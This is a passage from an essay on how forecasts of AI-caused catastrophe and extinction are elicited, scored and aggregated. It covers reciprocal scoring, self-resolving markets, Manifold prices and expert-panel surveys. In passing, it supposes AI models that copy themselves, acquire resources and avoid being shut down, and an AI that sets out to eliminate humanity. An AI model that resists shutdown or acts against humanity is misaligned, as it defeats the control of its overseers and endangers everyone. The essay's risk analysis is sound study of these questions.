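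A forecaster can win a prize by predicting a survivable catastrophe that everyone else dismisses, so a few prize-seekers might raise the forecast probability of such an event. Nobody can win a prize by predicting extinction, so bold guesses can only lower its forecast probability.

In March 2024 Metaculus began dividing tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score. Sylvain calculates that the best forecaster would have received an average of 21% of the money in past tournaments, compared with 41% under the previous rule. Squaring still rewards some risk-taking, because a sure total of 100 earns 10,000 shares of the prize, while an even chance of 50 or 150 earns 12,500 on average. Metaculus calls the rule essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, which is reasonable because luck then matters less.

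### Scoring forecasters against one another

None of these changes makes it possible to score a forecast after extinction. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by comparing forecasters with each other instead of with the outcome. The organizer recruits people with good track records, splits them into two groups that don't communicate, and asks both groups the same question. Each person's prize depends on the squared gap between their forecast and the other group's median. The organizer can pay as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about 2100.

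Reciprocal scoring is meant to make people give their honest best estimate because they expect others to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. But people could also settle on a lazy answer. In an example from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three answers match. They might say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they all settle on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone.

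However, if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they can win only by doing it too. This assumes that careful work leads everyone to the same forecast, which it plainly has not done on AI risk.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes under the Brier score. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery.

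The median score on the main measure of error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The Brier and reciprocal groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly did better than the control group. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. Both groups spent about the same time on the survey.

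This is good evidence that people work as hard to match experts as to match reality, at least over a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about extinction forecasts. The superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing under the Brier score, so they had a reason to be right, and so did anyone trying to match them. On a question about extinction, neither group will ever be scored against the outcome.

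A second study is closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under 13 different policies, most of which would never be tested. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the teams' recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But the method rewards forecasters for converging, so their agreement doesn't by itself show that they were right.

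### The lone pessimist

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 20% and expects the other group's median to be 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, she maximizes her expected prize by saying 2%. If she cares equally about the prize and about stating her belief, she says 11%. If she cares three times as much about the prize, she says 6.5%. An optimist who believes the chance is 0.01% has the same reason to say 2%, but this would shift his answer by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 18 for hers.

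The effect on the aggregate depends on how the organizer combines the forecasts. If five people believe 1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 36%, their median belief is 2% and their average is 10%. If they all guess the median correctly and report it instead of their own beliefs, the median stays at 2%, but the average drops to 2%, a fifth of the average belief.

Karger and colleagues reply that assuming the other group is biased is a losing strategy when its members have excellent records. They also consider a forecaster who knows something the other group may have missed, such as an article in a little-known language. If each of the other group's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so she should use the information in her forecast.

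Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, works better for Covid than for extinction. If a forecaster thinks extinction is likely, the other group's good record on questions that resolve within a year or two doesn't show her whether it is right about 2100. She may also expect its members to read the same articles and still disagree with her. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions and paid people for persuading others. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, so a pessimist there would have been right to expect the other forecasts to stay low.

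One solution is to ask each person for both their own belief and their prediction of what others will say, and to apply the reciprocal score only to the prediction. The pessimist can then honestly answer 20% for the first and 2% for the second. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with tests of how well people predict one another's judgments. But the pessimist still gets no reward for the accuracy of the 20%, which was the original problem.

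In the tournament, participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Perhaps people who judge others well also judge risk well. Another possible explanation is that superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates, outnumbered the AI experts, and people can guess the majority's view more easily when they share it. Too few outcomes are known to show which explanation is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts known answers for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-run forecasts on subjects such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks.

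### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

A later design lets the pessimist's evidence reach the people she will be scored against. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which forecasters report one after another. The market has a fixed chance of ending after each report, so nobody knows in advance whose forecast will be the last. The organizer pays all but a few of the forecasters according to how close they came to that final forecast.

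The payment uses a measure called cross-entropy. If the final forecast is f and an earlier forecaster said r, she receives

f × ln(r) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − r)

The forecaster is paid the logarithmic score she would get on average if the final forecast were the true probability. If the final forecast is 10%, she gets −0.33 for having said 10% and −0.47 for having said 1%. The organizer can add a fixed sum to make the payments positive. She does best by reporting the average of what she expects the final forecast to be.

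The last forecaster has seen more information than an earlier forecaster had, including her own report. If she trusts that person to use it properly, she has no reason to expect the final forecast to be higher or lower than hers, just as a sensible person doesn't expect tomorrow's evidence to change her mind in a particular direction. So she reports what she believes. Under reciprocal scoring, by contrast, the other group can't learn from her forecast because it never sees it.

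This works if people disagree because they have different information. If the pessimist expects later forecasters to see her 20% and return the forecast to 2%, she should still report 2%. As with the investors in Miller and in Diamond and Verrecchia, the result depends on whether people would change their minds after learning what the others know.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, because nothing outside the market anchors that price. If everyone expects a contract on extinction to finish at 2 cents, then 2 cents is the right price to pay, and the same goes for 60 cents. The paper describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, in which prices correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the organizers settled the contracts at the final prices.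 But the traders had believed throughout that real results would decide their winnings, so their accuracy is no evidence that a market would be accurate if traders knew it would settle without those results.

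## How wording, dates and averaging change the estimate

Even when forecasters care only about accuracy, their estimates depend on how the question is written. Whoever writes a question about a distant catastrophe has to choose how many deaths are enough, what counts as caused by AI, when the question closes, what to assume about the years before then, and who judges the outcome. Any of these choices can change the estimate severalfold.

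The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a recent example. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in 2025 and regularly surveys its 300 or so AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Wave 9 of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| AI causes | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
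|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | not reported | 62% | not reported |
| Deaths of more than 10% of people, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Deaths of more than 10% of people, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

### Fifty deaths or 800 million

The estimated probability of an AI disaster by 2050 falls from 62% to between 1% and 5% when the threshold rises from 50 deaths to more than 800 million. A journalist could therefore truthfully write either that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not or that they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

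The lower threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, is easier to meet than the dollar figure suggests. A single airliner crash caused by an AI error would presumably be enough. One question on the play-money site Manifold counts each death as $10 million of damage. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $500 million, or 0.5% of the $100 billion. Damage is also hard to define. Technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value after the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model went viral in early 2025, and a question writer has to say whether a loss like that counts.

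Forecasting questions define the loss of "10% of humanity" differently. In Wave 9, a catastrophe means that, of everyone living when a five-year period begins, more than a tenth have died by the time it ends. Nearly 4% of people die in any five years anyway, so on a literal reading of the question about all causes, a disaster that killed another 6% or 7% would qualify. Metaculus requires the world's population to fall by at least 10% within five years. Births would offset some of the deaths in a slow disaster, so it might have to kill about 14% of people to qualify.

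### What counts as caused by AI

The Wave 9 forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Some also mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions would exclude many of these cases, because they count only events in which the AI behaves unexpectedly and neither a human order nor careless monitoring is to blame. A forecaster who mainly fears terrorists with AI tools should therefore give a much lower estimate on those questions than on Wave 9.

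Some cases are hard to classify under any rule. A reader asked the creator of several Manifold markets whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus. The creator hadn't decided, but said the answer would depend partly on how much the AI had contributed to making the virus infectious and deadly, and on whether staff had made an obvious blunder.

Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. If the AI risk and the other risks were independent, the other risks would come to

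1 − (1 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.10) = 5.6%

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same formula to separate biological from other extinction risks. But some of the panel's forecasters find it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI, because they think AI is becoming involved in every route to one. In their view, little of the risk belongs in the 5.6% for catastrophes without AI, and the answer depends on how much AI involvement the question requires.

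Survey respondents don't always react to details such as the cause or date of a catastrophe. A 2023 survey of AI researchers randomly assigned each person one of three questions, which are printed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The second asked only about such disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the third only about those in the next 100 years. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports a median of 5% or 10% for each question. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words, but people may also have given a round number for "AI goes terribly wrong" without paying much attention to the cause or the date.

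### When the question closes

A later closing date can only raise the probability of the same event, but the size of the increase gives some indication of when people expect the danger. In the rapid scenario, the Wave 9 medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. The yearly risk also falls after 2050 in the slow scenario. These figures are rough because the median expert for one date may not be the median expert for another.

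The date matters most when people agree that something is dangerous but disagree about when the harm would come. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described a project that brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. But for a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

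The second question also covered less extreme disasters, such as an AI halving the human population and leaving the survivors much worse off. This probably explains only a little of the sceptics' jump from 0.1% to 30%, because they put the chance of more than 60% of humanity dying within any five-year period before 2100 at just 1%. Most of the rise seems to come from the later date. So someone who gives a low forecast for 2100 may think AI will be safe or may expect a catastrophe after 2100.

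A market's closing date also affects what traders can earn. In early 2025, two Manifold markets asked whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. One stood at 5% and the other, created by Eliezer Yudkowsky, at 13%. Yudkowsky's market closes in 2027 without an answer, so a worried trader can profit if the price rises before then. That may explain some of the gap, although his market probably also attracted more people who share his views.

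### Slow or rapid progress

An unconditional forecast combines a belief about how fast AI will improve with a belief about how dangerous it will be at that pace. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and that two forecasters both accept the panel's figures of 2% risk if it is slow and 10% if it is rapid. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance, so her overall estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. The other gives it a 90% chance and arrives at 9.2%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about the pace of progress. A third forecaster could be certain that progress will be slow and still put the risk at 9.2%, matching the second forecaster's estimate despite disagreeing about both the likely pace and the danger of slow progress.

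Experts are very uncertain about the pace of AI progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039 and the same chance that it comes after 2065. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts across the first waves, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

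Forecasters' views about the pace of AI progress can also change quickly. In mid-2025, the panel's superforecasters most often expected AI's impact by 2040 to match that of a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Nine months later, they most often chose "technology of the century", such as electricity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster who now thinks rapid progress is more likely should raise their unconditional estimate of catastrophe, even if they think AI is no more dangerous at a given pace than they did before.

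Conditional forecasts avoid this confusion, but they don't show that faster progress would itself cause all the extra risk. A world with rapid progress might also have weaker regulation or an arms race between governments, and forecasters will include those in the 10%. The institute sums up the difference as roughly fivefold, which fits the medians for 2050 and 2100, but the median for 2030 is more than 12 times higher in the rapid scenario.

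### Who decides the outcome

Someone also has to judge whether progress was rapid. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. They then estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute reported this expected share of panelists as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

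Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the answers were predicted shares of a vote. To see the difference, take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the vote, if the panel scores it by squared error, is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

An expert with the same expectations about her colleagues who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. Her answer equals the probability only if she expects everyone to judge correctly and agree. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, so the answers probably reflect both interpretations of the question.

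The institute corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers had defensible reasons for this wording. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can score the forecasts by counting the panelists' votes. The researchers also said that the report's main findings had other support. Still, they could have answered the question most readers cared about by also asking for each expert's own probability. The later question about artificial general intelligence is better in one respect, because experts give the probability that more than half the panel will agree, but their answers still reflect beliefs about the panel as well as about AI.

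A precise rule with an independent judge can also miss what people had in mind. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

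### Early indicators

Questions that resolve within a few years can partly replace a question nobody can score. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, a method for finding early events that would be highly informative about a distant one. A good early event is reasonably likely to happen and would change people's forecasts of the distant one if it did.

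Few indicators do both. In the project with worried and sceptical forecasters, participants said how they would change their estimates if various events happened by 2030. The answer to even the best single question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the two groups.

The sceptics said they would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models, found that the best ones could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, to be consistent they should lower their estimate to about 0.09%, so their view will very probably be almost the same in 2030.

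### A curve of smaller disasters

Another proposal is to run a series of markets on AI disasters, each with a higher death toll than the last, and see how fast the probability falls. Like contracts on near misses, these can pay out and build up a record. The trader who proposed this on Manifold expects the results to follow something like a power law, as deaths from wars and plagues roughly do. In a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same number.

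Suppose the markets give a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people by some date, and a 5% chance of one that kills at least 100,000. The probability halves with each tenfold increase, so

P(at least x deaths) = 20% × (x / 1,000)^−0.30

Extending the curve gives about 0.33% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 0.17% for the death of everyone. Extrapolating this far makes the estimates very sensitive to small errors in the market prices. If the second market had stood at 4% instead of 5%, the estimate for extinction would have been 0.08%, about half as high. Real prices can easily be wrong by more than a percentage point. In one series of Manifold markets on AI disasters before 2029, a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths stood at 56% and one with at least 1,000 deaths at 55%. These prices are inconsistent, because any disaster with at least 10,000 deaths also has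 at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

The extrapolation also assumes that the largest disasters on the curve have the same kinds of causes as the smallest. This is doubtful for AI. A faulty system that crashes a power grid might kill thousands, but an AI that set out to eliminate humanity would have no reason to stop at thousands. Suppose traders believe there is a separate 5% chance of such an attack. YES holders could not collect after it, so this belief would barely change the prices of the smaller contracts. The curve would still imply a 0.17% chance of extinction, even though traders believed it was above 5%.

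The curve could also err in the opposite direction. Some Wave 9 forecasters expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything kills a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the probability would fall faster at high death tolls than the curve implies.

It is safer to ask about the largest disasters directly and compare the answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* does this for pandemics, using forecasts of biological disasters that kill 1%, 10% or 100% of people. Someone who gave the same 5% chance to a pandemic and to extinction from a pandemic would have to believe that every pandemic kills everyone. The halving curve implies that half of all disasters that kill a tenth of humanity go on to kill everyone, while the superforecasters' medians in the institute's 2022 tournament imply about one in nine. But this method requires the survey to ask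 about extinction again, and that question is still hard to score.

### Percentages and one-in-a-million chances

The largest effect of wording in this literature comes from how people state their answer. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a survey of several hundred members of the public. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

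This suggests that using percentages makes the public's estimates of extinction risk too high. People mostly see percentages attached to fairly likely events, such as a party winning an election, so someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may pick 2% without meaning 1 in 50. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, and then put the chance at perhaps 15%.

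But the lower answers may be just as wrong in the other direction. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name" rather than a specific probability. The typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would imply a natural extinction risk of around 1 in 13,000 by 2100. Humans are surely harder to wipe out than most mammals, but 1 in 15 million for all causes combined still looks too low.

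The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, some readers thought that asking for odds would be enough to lower the answers, and others suspected that the examples had lowered them. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people can misjudge "1 in X" figures too, because some think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. It suggests presenting the same figure in several formats.

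The experiment tested only the public. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, most of whom already had views, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems right, but as one reader replied, the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. Researchers can test which format gives more accurate answers by asking people to forecast events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger said in 2024 that an early study of this kind, with a few hundred people, had found that some formats did better than others.

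### Averaging five forecasts

Suppose five people put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 40%. The median is the middle forecast. The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by five, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product. The table shows all three, and how each changes if the highest or lowest forecast becomes more extreme.

| Method | Original forecasts | 40% becomes 90% | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
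|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean | 1.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 10.3% | 20.3% | 10.3% |

The median is the hardest to distort, because a respondent who misreads the question or types 40% to make a point has little effect on it. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about the 2022 tournament, focuses on medians, and the Wave 9 figures are medians too. But the median also doesn't reflect how far above it the higher estimates are, so it would stay at 1% even if the top two forecasters became certain of disaster.

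Someone who trusts all five forecasters equally would naturally use the mean, 10.3%. This is the overall probability they would get by picking one forecaster at random and adopting that person's forecast. It is also the right number for calculating expected deaths, if each forecaster deserves equal weight. But one person's forecast contributes 8 of the 10.3 percentage points, and if that person uses percentages as loosely as the public seems to, the mean will be far too high.

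The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as equal to the step from 1% to 10%. That makes sense if people's estimates of rare events are usually wrong by being several times too high or too low. But a single forecast of zero makes the whole result zero. The results also don't add up to 100%, since the geometric mean of the five forecasts is 1.8% for a catastrophe and 88.1% for no catastrophe. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead makes the two probabilities add up to 100% and gives 2.0% for a catastrophe.

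Some researchers then push the combined forecast further from 50%, since people with different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. This often improves accuracy on ordinary questions. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would cut the 2.0% to 0.3%. But if the five people have all read the same arguments, they have no separate evidence to combine, and the adjustment only makes the forecast look more certain.

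All five people in this example answered honestly, but their median of 1% is a tenth of their average. The median therefore understates the risk, if understating means falling below the average belief of the people polled. Wave 9's medians of 2% and 10% probably understate it too, though by less, because a few high forecasts can raise an average much more than low ones can reduce it.

The choice of average also makes it harder to compare a forecasting platform with a market. Suppose the same five people had equal wealth and traded a contract that paid out normally. If they traded cautiously, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, the price would settle at 10.3 cents. If they each staked everything on one side, as in Manski's model, it would settle at 20 cents. A platform that published their median forecast would show 1%.

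## Who takes part and how their estimates differ

The same five answers can produce a forecast of 1%, 10% or 20%, depending on the method used to combine them. The choice of people can matter just as much. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the price on Manifold for that outcome was 14% in June 2026.

### Real-money contracts and US rules

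Kalshi and Polymarket take bets on many kinds of disaster. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* mentions contracts on whether a Category 5 hurricane will hit the United States before 2027 and whether there will be a huge earthquake by 30 June. But neither exchange appears to list a contract on AI killing a large share of humanity. People who say markets imply little risk of an AI catastrophe are therefore probably relying on share prices, interest rates or play-money sites.

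US rules could make such a contract hard to list. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets, can block contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. It approved a new procedure for these decisions in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). An exchange can list a contract before any review. The CFTC then has ten days to open a review, which normally lasts 90 days, and the contract stays listed if the CFTC issues no order. No subject is banned automatically, but the CFTC expects to object to the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination.

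AI catastrophe isn't on that list, but a contract on it could still fall under the rule. The CFTC's June proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would treat a contract as involving war or terrorism if either could cause the event. In one of its examples, a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date involves assassination, unless the terms limit it to other causes such as resignation or electoral defeat.

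A contract on AI killing a tenth of humanity could pay out if terrorists killed that many people with a virus they had designed using AI. If the CFTC applies the final rule as it proposed in June, an exchange would have to exclude that case and any involving war. The contract would then resemble the Metaculus questions that count only AI malfunctions, and its price would be lower because it covered fewer disasters. Anyone who overlooked the exclusions would underestimate how likely traders thought an AI catastrophe was.

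The rule also limits some proposed substitutes. Stuart Armstrong suggested a contract on a conventional war between nuclear powers, which is the kind the CFTC expects to block. Under the June proposal, contracts on economic growth, interest rates and new laws would generally fall outside the rule, so an exchange could offer one on whether Congress will restrict AI. The CFTC also considers whether traders could use a contract to hedge a risk. They could hedge against a survivable catastrophe, but not against extinction, because nobody would be left to use the payout.

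### Manifold's extinction markets

On Manifold, users create the markets, and those on extinction are popular. In June 2026, the market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 5%, according to *Manifold Markets* from the tracking site Accrue. It had 1,105 traders and a volume of 7.3 million points, the 14th highest of about 185,000 markets. A similar market for 2100 stood at 14%, with 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million points, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

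Taken literally, these prices imply a risk of about 1.5% a year until 2030 and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. A sudden tenfold drop in 2030 is hard to believe, even though some people expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years. The 2030 market was also already at 5% in early 2025. If traders had thought the yearly risk was constant, the price should have fallen to about 3.5% by June 2026 as the time left shrank. Either traders had become more worried or the price hardly responds to the time remaining.

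Prices on related markets can also contradict each other. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct* pointed out that extinction from any cause was trading below extinction from AI, although the first includes the second. Normally a trader could profit by buying YES on the cheaper contract and NO on the more expensive one. Here she would not be alive to collect on the YES contract, so she would do better to buy only NO, and nothing forces the two prices to be consistent.

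For this reason, some users treat these markets as opinion polls. A reader of Kendiukhov's list of AI doom markets called them "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's name for its points). *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* makes the same comparison. Someone who buys YES on extinction and holds it can't win, so she is presumably expressing an opinion, and the more points she spends, the more her opinion counts.

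Traders have only a weak incentive to buy NO. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues that they are pushed toward NO because people who buy it can win, but the returns are small. Someone who bought NO on the 2100 market for 86 points in June 2026 would receive 100 points after more than 73 years, a return of 0.2% a year. The return on the 2030 market is about 1.5% a year. As Scrooge McDuck notes, traders can earn more elsewhere.

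Very few people set the price in the smaller markets. In February 2026, a Manifold market with about eight traders, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, implied a 78% chance that rogue AI would cause at least a million deaths by 2100.

Some traders allow for the missing payouts when they interpret a price. In March 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5%. A commenter, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that an AI that killed that many people would usually kill everyone, so the market was mainly about the less likely case in which half a billion people die and Manifold can still settle bets. Clara's break-even price also leaves out extinction.

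The Manifold market *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* gives pessimists a way to profit even if humanity survives. In 2100, its creator plans to ask experts what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. Someone who thinks the risk is high can profit if the experts agree that humanity was lucky. The market stood at 38% in September 2025, with about 17 traders. But the experts will know that humanity survived, which may make the danger look smaller to them than it was. Traders also have to wait until 2100, and one asked what would happen if the creator was dead by then.

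### Why Manifold may attract worried people

Manifold became popular early on among readers of blogs that have discussed the dangers of AI for years, so its users are not a cross-section of informed people. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave the founders an early grant and created the site's sixth most traded market. The eighth is about a bet Yudkowsky made on UFOs. People who find these writers unconvincing are less likely to have joined, which probably raises the price of extinction contracts.

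Whether a price understates the risk depends on whose beliefs it is supposed to represent. Suppose Manifold's users put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25% on average, and informed people in general put it at 5%. A price of 14% would understate the users' average belief but overstate the wider group's.

On Metaculus, lbiii (2024) asked nearly the same question in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. In October 2025, the forecast from 76 people was 2%, while Manifold's price was seven times as high. Neither site can reward someone for correctly predicting extinction, so that doesn't by itself explain the difference. The two sites have different users and combine their views differently.

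### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general answered the same questions under the same rules. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams with others from their own group, and finally joined mixed teams in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other.

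In the tournament, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The table shows the final median estimates for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons cause a catastrophe | 4% | 8% |

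These forecasts predate ChatGPT's release, so they show what the participants thought in 2022. The institute's 2026 panel gives more recent estimates.

If both groups had held the same beliefs and responded to the rules in the same way, they would have given the same answers. Suppose people receive a score only if humanity survives, and care equally about that score and stating their true belief. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the risk is q reports q / (2 − q). A superforecaster who reported 0.38% would believe the risk is about 0.76%, and an expert who reported 3% would believe it is about 5.8%. The incentive would roughly halve both estimates, but the expert's would be almost eight times the superforecaster's with or without it.

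Superforecasters might respond more strongly to the same incentive, since many have spent years competing for good scores. But if both groups believed the risk was 3% and the experts cared only about honesty, superforecasters would have to value the score about seven times as much as honesty to report 0.38%. That is hard to believe when the score would arrive in 2100. Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-run questions, would also tend to narrow the gap. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in belief, although both groups could still have shaded their estimates.

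How the institute recruited people may explain part of that difference. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. People who fear AI are also more likely to make a career of studying its risks. So a panel of specialists in AI risk will probably lean toward concern from the start.

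The AI Impacts survey, which covered AI researchers in general rather than only such specialists, also produced medians of 5% or 10%. Its questions covered more outcomes than the tournament's, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond. Still, the survey gives little reason to think that the institute's AI experts were unusually worried.

The mix of participants also affects any single estimate for the whole tournament. Suppose all 89 superforecasters had answered 0.38% and all 80 experts had answered 3%. The overall median would have been 0.38%. If the institute had invited five fewer superforecasters and five more experts, it would have been 3%. Real answers are more spread out, so the same change would move the median less.

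### Forecasts that have now resolved

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 short-run questions from the tournament whose answers were known. It found that the two groups were about equally accurate, even though the superforecasters had earned their title on short-run questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

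| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts assigned the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the outcomes are closely related, since better language models raise all these scores at once. The odds should therefore be higher than the 2 to 4 to 1 that a single result would justify, but much lower than 65 to 1.

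The experts had no advantage on the questions about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps experts tend to overestimate progress in the technologies they study, and AI happened to be the one that advanced faster than almost everyone expected.

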